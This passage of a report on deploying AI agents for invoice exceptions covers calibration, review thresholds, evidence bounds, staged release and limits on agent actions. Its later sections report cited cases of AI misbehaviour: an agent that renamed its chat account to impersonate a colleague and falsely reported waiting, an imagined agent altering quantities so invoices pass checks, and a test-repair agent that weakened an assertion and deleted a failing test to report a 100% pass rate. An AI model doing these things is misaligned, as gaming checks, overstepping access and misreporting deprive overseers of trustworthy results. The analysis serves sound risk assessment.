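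Ranking is enough if the firm only wants to hold the least certain invoices, for instance the 40 a week its clerks have time to check. It is also enough for a fixed threshold, provided the firm sets the threshold using real outcomes rather than trusting the agent's stated confidence. Calibration matters when the firm uses that confidence in a calculation. Suppose holding an invoice costs £5 and a wrong payment loses the full amount. For a £60 invoice at 92% confidence, the expected loss appears to be £4.80, so the firm pays. If the agent is really right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is £18 and the firm should have held the invoice. The firm also needs calibrated confidence to compare the agent with the rules on a single invoice, or to forecast how many errors the agent will make next month.

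Chatrath and colleagues measured the benefit of having an agent's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They accepted the agent's verdict if its confidence reached a threshold and sent the rest to a clinician, aiming for at least 76% of all audits to be right. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but 39.2% of audits went to a clinician with GPT-5.4, compared with 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601, and its combined system was also slightly more accurate. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were essentially unrelated, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

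Chatrath and colleagues used hypothetical clinicians in this comparison and assumed they would get 90% of the cases right, regardless of difficulty. When the researchers lowered the assumed accuracy to 80%, the average share of audits that needed review, across all the systems and a range of targets, rose from 53% to 76%.

Comparisons at a single target can also mislead, because many agents state only a few different confidence levels. If an agent only ever states 90% or 95%, a firm can't set a useful threshold at 93%. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate and Qwen ranked its answers better, but Qwen needed review for 61.9% of the audits and MiniMax for 33.9%, because no threshold available for Qwen came close to the target without overshooting it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the target sent every audit to a clinician. In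 the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models on LifeEval were multiples of five.

### How often current models guess

Some agents also decline on their own when they don't know an answer, and current models differ widely in how often they do. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business, and allows a model to refuse. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it refused or answered only in part. In this version, launched in October, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.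 This means that when GPT-6 Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

A model that answers more questions correctly can still be worse at declining the ones it would get wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October version, at 68%, but its net score, which subtracts points for wrong answers, was only 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable was wrong on 22% of the questions and gave no full answer on 10%. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, was right on about 59%, wrong on about 5% and gave no full answer on the rest.

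At the wholesaler's prices, holding a case costs a tenth as much as an error, so Fable's results on 100 such questions would cost as much as 23 errors, and Carbon's as much as about 8. Carbon would remain cheaper until holding a case cost about 65% as much as an error. The most accurate model may therefore be the wrong choice when wrong answers are expensive and the agent can safely stop.

These questions test general knowledge, though, while the wholesaler's agent works from the correspondence it is given. A model that rarely guesses at obscure facts might still guess at the meaning of a handwritten credit note. The firm should calculate the same rate on the invoices it routes to the agent.

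### Recalibrating and setting a second threshold

The router's threshold decides which invoices the agent receives. The firm also needs a second threshold, below which the agent must decline and pass the invoice to a person or a safe stop. To set it, the firm can do the following:

1. Collect routed invoices for which it knows the right outcome, and divide them at random into two halves.
2. Run the agent on the first half, and record its stated confidence and whether it was right.
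3. Replace each stated confidence with the share of answers that were right at that level. If there are many levels, fit a smooth curve through them instead.
4. Apply Chow's rule to the corrected chance of an error to decide when the agent must decline.
5. Fix the threshold and test it on the second half.

In the example, the correction lowers the agent's stated confidence from 99% to 95% on 3,000 of the hard invoices and from 92% to 70% on the other 2,000. At the earlier break-even point, the agent should decline an invoice if its chance of being wrong is above 10%. (The 6% limit applied before the call to the agent. By this point, the firm has paid for the call whether or not it uses the answer.) Without the correction, the agent would decide all 5,000 invoices and get 750 wrong, because both stated confidence levels clear the limit. With the correction, it declines the 2,000 invoices at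 70% and gets 150 of the other 3,000 wrong. The weighted cost of the whole system falls from 7,975 to 3,975. The correction doesn't make the agent more accurate, and the AUROC stays the same because the invoices are still ranked in the same order of confidence.

The labelled invoices must be ones that the router would send to the agent. Lehmann and colleagues fitted their correction to clean images, and it didn't help with the cloudy ones. A correction fitted to a random sample of the wholesaler's invoices would leave the numbers at 99% and 92%, because they are already accurate over all invoices. If the firm changes its router or its agent, it should fit the correction again.

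The same problem can recur among the routed invoices. When the agent states 92% confidence, it might be right on 80% of credit disputes and 50% of mergers, so a single correction to 70% would be wrong for both. With enough examples, the firm can fit a separate correction for each type. Chatrath and colleagues tried a cruder version, which sent every "data missing" and "ambiguous" verdict to a clinician whatever the agent's confidence. On average, it needed clinicians to review 48.9% of audits, against 53.0% with the confidence threshold alone, although the researchers had expected it to waste clinicians' time. Confidence still helped to rank answers within each kind of verdict, so a firm would probably do best to use both verdict type and confidence.

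Testing on the second half matters because the threshold that does best on one set of cases does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on 375 audits, tested it on another 375, and passed it only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound reached the target. 46% of the thresholds passed when they aimed exactly at the target on the first half, and 95% passed when they aimed five points above it. One system, GLM-5.2, reached 76.2% on the second half against a target of 76%, but failed because the lower end of its bound was 72.5%. If a firm responds to a failure by adjusting the threshold on the second half, it needs a third set of cases to test the new threshold.

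Like the rule for sending invoices to the agent, this threshold belongs in ordinary code, not in the agent's instructions. The firm needs it even if the first stage has a guarantee like the one in the CommonsenseQA test, because that guarantee doesn't cover the cases sent to the agent.

Someone still has to process the invoices that the agent declines. If clerks take all 2,000 and get 8% of them wrong, as they do for hard invoices in general, they add 160 errors to the agent's 150. Their error rate may well be higher, since these invoices were the hardest for the agent.

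### Whether better models will solve the problem

A firm might reasonably expect these checks to become unnecessary as models improve, and some evidence supports this. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for chat models. The reasoning models were hardly better at the task itself, so the difference was almost entirely in how well they judged their chances. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was also 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy.

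LifeEval is a favourable test, however, because the difficulty is clear from the question. Predicting a death to within one year is obviously harder than predicting it to within 20. On the medical audits, where agents had to judge for themselves how hard each case was, newer reasoning models did less well. The AUROC scores of all 16 systems were between 0.56 and 0.71, and Claude Opus 5, one of the three most accurate, scored 0.68. Models that know more aren't reliably better at judging when to decline, either. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy it had recorded on AA-Omniscience, but did worse than the leading models on hallucination.

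Training can even make the problem worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They then tested it on eight sets of non-mathematics questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension. These questions were out-of-distribution, meaning they differed from the training problems, as routed invoices may differ from the cases a commercial agent was trained on.

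| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Rewards for right answers | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Rewards for right answers and calibration | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| The same, after practice with low confidence | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Rewarding the model only for right answers made both measures slightly worse. Adding a reward for calibration helped, but confidence still didn't follow difficulty closely. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

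Wang and colleagues traced this to the model's behaviour before training, when it stated a confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of its answers. Reinforcement learning can only adjust responses that the model produces, so they first trained it on its own past answers, labelled with a wide range of realistic confidence levels. Adding this step produced the results in the last row of the table. Without reinforcement learning, the step cut the ECE to 0.255 but lowered the AUROC to 0.612, so a vendor that reports only an improved ECE may be selling a model that is worse at ranking.

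Better training helps, but even an excellent agent can be calibrated on average and overconfident on the cases a router picks. The problem goes away only if the agent is calibrated on each kind of case, or if it becomes so accurate that the firm should act on every answer. The second is plausible for the wholesaler. If the agent made a third as many errors, its error rate on the worse group of hard invoices would fall from 30% to 10%, where acting and holding cost the same. The agent would then probably start receiving invoices that the firm now holds or gives to clerks, and the firm would have to check the agent's confidence on those.

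### Calibrating a whole run

So far, the agent has reported its confidence only once, at the end of its work. But an agent may take a dozen steps to handle an invoice, and the later steps can look consistent even when they rest on an early mistake. If it looks up the wrong company in the register, it may read that company's merger notice correctly, match the new name to the letter, and report high confidence in a payment to the wrong firm.

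In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimate an agent's chance of success from its whole run. They record the probabilities that the language model assigns to its own words at each step, and reduce them to 48 measurements, such as how uncertain the model was at the first step and how its confidence changed between steps. They then use runs with known outcomes to fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability of success.

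| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the hardest test, calibration improved most but ranking improved least. The average squared gap between the new confidence figures and the outcomes was 0.090. Giving every run a confidence of 10% would produce the same result if the agent were right a tenth of the time. The method therefore probably achieved its low ECE on that test mainly by giving almost every run a low score. This would still help a firm by stopping the agent from acting on answers that are nearly always wrong, but it wouldn't help much in finding the few that are right.

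The method suits a firm with few labelled cases. In tests with 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA, it was more accurate and more stable than larger neural networks. But the agents in the tests ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The method also needs word probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

A firm also has to decide what counts as a successful run. In the medical audits, 21.9% of the runs had a serious procedural defect, though some of these still reached a correct verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average share of audits that needed review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. If the wholesaler's agent pays the right amount after reading the wrong company's file, the firm should probably count that as a failure too, because the same mistake could easily cause a wrong payment next time.

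When word probabilities aren't available, the firm can ask the agent to rate its work on more than confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 tasks and rate each answer from 1 to 10 on several scales, including the effort it took and the model's ability to do the task. For most models, the effort or ability rating predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single rating raised the AUROC by an average of 6.7 points for commercial models and 8.9 for open ones. The researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results, so the real gains are probably a little smaller.

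Effort was the better guide on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence were better on tasks that needed recall. Averaging all the ratings did worse than using confidence alone, but a model trained to weigh them did better. The wholesaler can collect these ratings on the same labelled invoices it uses for recalibration, and keep the ones that best separate the agent's right answers from its wrong ones.

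## Gathering enough evidence from few cases

The wholesaler needs labelled hard invoices to recalibrate the agent and to run any other check on how it handles them. The firm receives 5,000 hard invoices a year, and someone has to work out the right answer to each one before the firm knows whether the agent got it right.

Published test scores are a poor replacement. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compiles results from ten benchmarks for AI agents, each with 45 to 607 tasks. The median agent failed 27.2% of the tasks on one benchmark and 76.7% on another, so an average score depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose. No benchmark samples from the wholesaler's invoices, and the wholesaler's router chooses tasks in its own way. Even an agent that gets all 45 tasks right on the smallest benchmark could have an error rate of 6% on tasks of the same kind.

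### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the agent handles $n$ randomly chosen hard invoices without a mistake. If its true error rate is $e$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To show an error rate below 1%, the firm needs about 300 cases with no mistakes. If the agent makes one mistake, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the firm needs about 470 cases. With two mistakes, it needs about 630.

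Good agents often fail this test, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 cases. The firm should also set the number of cases in advance, because testing until the bound looks good makes the result too favourable.

Estimating a rate takes more cases than ruling out a high one. To measure an error rate $e$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, the firm needs about

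$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, e(1-e)}{d^2}$$

Estimating a 15% error rate with a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires 1,225 labelled cases. With a margin of 5 points, 196 are enough.

| What the firm wants to show | Hard invoices needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 10%, no mistakes seen | 29 | 2 days |
| Error rate below 1%, no mistakes seen | 300 | 3 weeks |
| A 15% error rate, to within 2 points | 1,225 | 3 months |
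| At most two payments to fraudsters a year, none seen | 7,500 | 18 months |
| At most one ruinous payment in 20 years, none seen | 300,000 | 60 years |

These times assume that clerks label every hard invoice the firm receives. They also apply to hard invoices as a whole, but most questions about the agent concern a particular type. If the firm receives 20 invoices a year that are affected by a merger, and the agent gets all 20 right, its error rate on them could still be as high as 14%. That is above the 10% break-even point for holding an invoice, so a year without errors isn't enough to justify letting the agent decide. Showing a rate below 1% would take 15 years.

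Luck also matters more when there are many rare types. If a firm sees 50 types of case 20 times each in a year, and the agent has a 15% chance of getting any case wrong, about two types will have no errors that year by chance. A manager looking for types the agent has mastered will pick those two.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, handles limited evidence by allowing three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is above the required level, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If an agent gets 20 out of 20 cases right, the interval runs from 84% to 100%, so the result is inconclusive if the required level is 90%. The firm can then keep clerks on merger invoices without claiming that the agent is bad at them.

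### Failure on demand

Safety engineers have long worked with systems that act only in rare events. A reactor's shutdown system sits idle until something goes wrong, so failures per hour is a poor measure of its reliability. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it is needed. The agent's error rate on routed cases is the same kind of measure.

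IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sorts them into four levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's guidance on how much failure-free history each level requires. At 95% confidence, the lowest level, for failure probabilities from 1% to 10%, requires 300 demands without a failure. The next level requires 3,000 and the highest requires 300,000. These figures match the 3/n rule at the strict end of each level's range. The wholesaler's agent, at 15%, wouldn't qualify for the lowest level.

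The probability of failure on demand is an average over the demands that occur, like $E[t]$ in Eckhardt and Lee's theorem, so it changes with the mix of demands. The agent errs 30% of the time on some of the hard invoices. If those made up 60% of the hard invoices instead of 40%, the same agent's error rate on hard invoices would rise from 15% to 20%. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) gives a real example from about 3,000 programs written to solve the same simple problem. The share of programs that failed ranged from 10.1% on the easiest inputs to 22.8% on the hardest, so the choice of inputs alone could more than double the average failure rate.

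Testing is impractical for confirming very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered software that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one. That one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

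Finding and fixing faults one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers repaired a program each time it failed, and projected that the program would need about 17 repairs to become that reliable. Finding the last fault alone would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed. Combining two systems doesn't help either, because showing that they almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that one system almost never fails.

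The wholesaler's needs are far more modest, but the last row of the earlier table has the same problem. No realistic test can show that the agent will make a ruinous payment less than once in 20 years, so the firm has to prevent such payments by other means.

### Cases that no sample contains

All these bounds assume that future cases come from the same pool as the tested ones, in the same proportions. If the government introduces a new tax next spring, none of last year's invoices will include it, so the agent's 300 clean cases provide no bound on its error rate for invoices that do. Those cases may still be encouraging if the agent got them right for reasons that also apply to the new invoices, but that is a judgement about the agent and can't be calculated from the formula. Fraudsters also break the assumption, because they choose what to send.

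Daniels and Tudor think this rules out most statistical claims about software. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. Others, including Ladkin and Littlewood, reply that even if a program always fails on a given input, nobody knows when that input will arrive, so failures can still be treated as random. That seems reasonable for the wholesaler's ordinary mix of hard invoices, which come from hundreds of unconnected suppliers. It is much less convincing after the law changes or the agent's vendor updates the model. Daniels and Tudor argue that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter.

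The firm can estimate the chance that the next invoice will fail in a way it hasn't yet seen, provided that type of failure already exists. Suppose clerks check 1,000 of the agent's hard invoices, sort its 150 mistakes by cause, and find 12 causes that occur only once. If the firm removed any one of those 12 invoices, its cause would be missing from the rest. Those invoices make up 1.2% of the sample, which is therefore a fair estimate of the chance of an unseen type of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) turns this count into an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it. The paper tests the bound by drawing repeatedly from a fixed collection of 4,961 sessions, so that the true chance of an unseen failure can be calculated. But a fixed collection can't produce anything new. The bound covers rare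 failures that the sample missed, but not new types of failure such as those caused by the new tax.

A bound is therefore of little use without its conditions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives similar bounds for agents on multi-step tasks, presents its reanalysis of a published evaluation as a conditional calculation, not a statement about the systems. The wholesaler could do the same by recording the agent's version, the router's settings and the dates of the invoices next to every figure.

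### Shadow running and other substitutes

A firm that can't wait years for evidence has several partial substitutes. One is shadow running, where the agent processes real hard invoices but the firm acts only on the clerks' decisions. This gives the right mix of cases without risking money, but it doesn't make rare cases arrive faster.

The clerks also make mistakes, getting 8% of hard invoices wrong, while the agent gets 15% wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the clerks and the agent will disagree on about 21% of these invoices, and a firm that assumed the clerks were always right would take that as the agent's error rate. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the apparent error rate could be as low as 7%. A second clerk should settle the disagreements and also check a sample of the invoices on which the agent and the first clerk agreed.

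Shadow running also can't show what happens after the agent acts. If the agent proposes to write to a supplier, nobody sends the letter, so the firm never learns what the agent would have done with the reply. *agent-risk* (2026), on assessing changes to AI agents, points out a related weakness in paired live runs. They measure the gap between the predicted and actual rates of harm, but errors at different points in a run can cancel out, so a small gap doesn't show that the prediction was right at each step.

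Replaying old invoices is faster. The firm can run the agent on several years of merger invoices in an afternoon, provided it removes any letters that arrived after the decision and give away the answer. The mix of old cases may differ from the current one, a problem that *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes as common in test collections. The usual remedy is to reweight the cases. Suppose the firm has 450 old credit disputes and 50 old mergers, but routed invoices are now split evenly between the two. It can calculate the error rate for each type and take the simple average. The result is about as precise as one from 180 invoices drawn from the current mix, because half of it depends on only 50 mergers. Reweighting can't help with a type of invoice that has no old examples.

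The firm can also test the agent on invented hard invoices. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends simulated tests because collecting labelled cases takes so long. These tests are good for finding failures: if the agent pays a made-up fraudster even once, the firm has found an important weakness. Passing them all is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because they cover only the problems their writer thought of. Three hundred variations on 20 real mergers also aren't 300 independent cases, since an agent that misunderstands one merger will probably misunderstand most of its variations. Running the agent 15 times on each of the 20 doesn't produce 300 independent cases either.

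### Staged release in Utah

Staged release lets the agent make real decisions and reduces human checking as its record grows. One example is a Utah pilot that began in October 2026, in which Nolla Health's AI system prescribes topical acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its work daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

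If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the error rate is probably below 3%. If physicians check all 500 in the second stage and find no errors, the rate is probably below 0.6%. Perfect results are unlikely, though. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real cases. If they disagree with 4 of the first 100, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. A bad reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among 500 patients.

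These limits are probably acceptable for acne creams. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't cover oral drugs or severe acne. Nolla hopes this will leave dermatologists more time for complex patients, which is the reverse of the wholesaler's design. A year without problems would provide evidence about routine cases but almost none about the cases the system excludes.

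Other pilots in the state set numerical targets. Legion's AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions, and according to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The system can pass the first stage with four disagreements, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. It can pass the second with nine, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 1.6%. A firm that wants to be confident of a 99% success rate should therefore set a stricter target than 99% agreement in the sample.

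JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a third pilot, Doctronic's system for renewing common prescriptions. Clinicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could approve renewals in that class on its own. A good record on common drugs would therefore not exempt rare ones from review. At the wholesaler, merger invoices would take more than 12 years to reach the same quota, so clerks would keep reviewing them, as they should with so little evidence.

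Doctronic's early results also show how hard it is to judge correctness. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. The figure rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the disputed cases. But reviewing only the disputed cases can only raise the figure, because nobody rechecks the renewals the first physician approved.

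Utah officials told the state's medical licensing board that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*). If two physicians agree on only 91% of cases, at least one is wrong on the other 9%, so on average each is wrong on at least 4.5% of cases. Even a flawless system would then agree with the average physician on no more than 95.5% of cases and would probably fail a 98% agreement target. The wholesaler should find out how often two of its clerks agree before it sets a target for its agent.

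### When the remaining cases get harder

The evidence also goes out of date, sometimes because the firm has improved its system. Suppose the programmers study the 3,000 easier invoices among the hard ones, of which the agent gets 5% wrong, and write rules that get only 1% wrong. The router then stops sending those invoices to the agent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices sent to the agent | 5,000 | 2,000 |
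| Errors by the agent | 750 | 600 |
| Agent's error rate | 15% | 30% |
| Errors by the new rules | – | 30 |
| Errors on routine invoices | 475 | 475 |
| Total errors | 1,225 | 1,105 |

The unchanged agent's error rate rises while total errors fall, as happened when the firm first adopted the split. But a 30% error rate is well above the break-even point, so the firm should now hold the remaining invoices or give them to clerks.

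Measuring the agent has also become harder. Estimating a 30% error rate to within 2 points takes about 2,000 labelled cases, which is now a year's supply. Each time the programmers turn a well-understood type of case into rules, the agent is left with the types that have the fewest examples.

The firm can tell whether the mix of invoices got harder or the agent got worse by comparing error rates within each type of invoice, which stay at 5% and 30% in this example. It can also keep a fixed set of labelled hard invoices and run the agent on it every month. If the score on that set falls, the agent has probably changed. The firm should refresh the set occasionally and never use it to adjust the agent's instructions, or the score will gradually come to overstate the agent's accuracy.

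### Drift and missing labels

A router trained last year may have an outdated estimate of the agent's strengths. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) studied this problem in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* with human experts, whose accuracy changes as they tire. They built two routers that account for these changes. One learns a separate rule for each point in a working session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, including whether the expert's last known answer was right.

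Both routers beat a standard one by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points at sorting photographs, in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people. When Mou and colleagues replayed the people's actual answers, the recurrent router gained about as much, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. On chest X-rays, the new routers raised the whole system's AUROC from 0.792 to about 0.837. The radiologist in that test was simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare.

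Most of the benefit came from learning a regular daily pattern. Even with no feedback about the expert's answers, the recurrent router kept nearly all of its gain on the photographs. Feedback mattered more when accuracy fell unexpectedly, but even with a 15-point drop, it added only about 0.6 points for the expert it helped most. A router can learn that a clerk tires every afternoon, but an agent that changes whenever its vendor releases an update follows no such pattern, so the wholesaler would have to rely on feedback and should expect a smaller benefit.

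The feedback is also incomplete, because the router learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it passes on. A router that rarely passes cases on can't detect when the expert recovers. If the agent handles mergers badly in March and the router stops sending it mergers, an update in June could fix the problem without anyone noticing. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on a few cases just to gather feedback. The wholesaler can do this in shadow mode, without putting any payments at risk.

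Retraining on routed cases alone causes a related problem, known as selective labels. Suppose 400 invoices a year mention a merger. The router sends the 100 with conflicting fields to the agent, and clerks later establish that the rules would have got 60 of them wrong. The rules process the other 300 and get 6 wrong, but nobody checks these 300. A new router trained only on the checked invoices learns that the rules fail on 60% of invoices that mention a merger, when the true figure is 16.5%. It may then send all 400 to the agent, including the 300 that the rules were handling well.

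The bias can also hide mistakes. The glassware invoice with the wrong crate size never reached the agent, so it has no label, and retraining can't help the router catch the next error like it. Each new router then determines which labels are available to train the one after it.

The random audit of invoices left with the rules can correct this if the firm also runs the agent on the sampled invoices and weights the results. If clerks check one in ten of the 300 unrouted merger invoices, each of those 30 should count ten times in training. The firm can check some types more often than others if it records each invoice's chance of being picked. Every invoice needs some chance, because weighting can't account for invoices that could never be picked.

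### What to track for each branch

Utah requires Legion to report every month on approvals and refusals, agreement with physicians, complaints and harm to patients. The wholesaler needs a similar report, with separate figures for each route that an invoice can take:

| Branch | Figures to track |
|---|---|
| Kept by the rules | Number of invoices; errors and missed hard invoices in the random audit |
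| Decided by the agent | Number and error rate for each type; score on the fixed set; version of the agent |
| Held or given to clerks | Number; waiting time; clerks' errors; share that the agent would have got right |
| Whole system | Share of invoices routed; total errors; weighted cost |

Each error rate should include a confidence interval and the number of labelled cases it is based on. Otherwise, a case type with no errors in 20 invoices looks better than one with two errors in 2,000.

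The figures are most useful together. If the agent's error rate rises while its score on the fixed set stays the same, the router is probably sending it harder invoices. If both get worse after an update, the firm should go back to the old version or return to shadow running. If the share of invoices routed falls while the audit finds more missed hard invoices, the problem is probably in the router.

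## Limiting what the agent may do

Since testing can't rule out a ruinous payment, the wholesaler has to limit the agent's actions so that it can't make one, whatever it decides. The right limits depend on how agents fail.

### Errors that carry over from step to step

When a classifier misreads an invoice, it produces one wrong label, and the error doesn't affect the next invoice. But an agent takes several steps, and each can affect the next. For example, if the wholesaler's agent wrongly concludes that two suppliers have merged, it may update the supplier register and later treat its own entry as proof of the merger.

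*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which had an administrator's login for the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and never changed it back. It sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

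The researchers also used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also can't undo effects outside it, such as a renamed account or a payment. Because the sample included only failed runs, the figures show how failures develop but not how common they are.

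### Lack of skill and the wrong goal

An agent can fail on an unfamiliar case because it lacks the skill, or because it skilfully pursues something its users didn't want. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces this distinction to Christiano in 2018. An agent that lacks skill might miss a merger in the company register and return a half-empty form, which a simple check would catch. An agent with the wrong goal might learn that invoices leave the exceptions queue once the quantities agree, and so change the warehouse's figure from 38 crates to 40. The invoice would then pass every check, and a more capable agent would be better at making such changes.

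Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The best-known experiments date from 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two more. In the first, agents trained where chests outnumbered keys two to one still collected every key when keys were plentiful and only half were useful. In the second, Gopher, a language model that had learned to ask for missing values before working out an expression, still asked questions when nothing was missing.

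Correct training data doesn't rule this out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent trained on correct labels may learn to give either the right answer or the answer a human would give. Both score perfectly in training and differ only when the human would be wrong. The wholesaler's agent could likewise learn to identify what the firm owes or what a clerk would approve. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training on feedback may reward an agent for seeming correct, and that over a long task a small difference in goals can affect many actions before anyone notices.

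Recent work also suggests that agents can behave predictably in unfamiliar conditions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then had them choose between pairs of objects, which their training had not covered. For each agent, a simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object it chose more often in about 90% of the others. Agents trained on one goal and then another also kept some preference for features of the first.

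If commercial agents behave similarly, an agent given an unusual invoice might consistently pursue a goal that it learned early in training and that the wholesaler knows nothing about. This is only a possibility, because handling invoices is very different from solving mazes. But *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related finding in language models, where further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make a model misbehave much more broadly.

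*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found that choosing training situations adversarially helps agents learn the intended goal, probably because the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different actions in more of those situations. The wholesaler can apply this idea by testing its agent on invoices where the quickest way to clear the queue is wrong. It should run each invoice several times. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, it probably has the wrong goal or has misunderstood the task. If the mistakes vary, the agent may be taking actions that serve no goal, a possibility raised in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a January 2026 paper listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

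### An agent that repaired failing tests

An exception handler is code that runs when something goes wrong, and some systems now use an AI agent as one. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied an agent that repaired automated tests of a business website. The tests were scripts that clicked through the site and checked the results. When a script failed, the agent revised it and ran it again, up to 16 times. The system had written most of the scripts, so the agent was often correcting the system's own mistakes rather than repairing software known to work.

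The system produced 300 reports over 126 days, covering ten families of tests. In seven families, all the remaining tests eventually passed. One of these families had needed no repair, and the results for two of the other six were misleading. In one, the agent replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with one that almost any value would pass. In the other, it deleted a test that kept failing, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate. The agent's only measure of success was whether the tests passed, and in both families it met that measure without fixing the problem.

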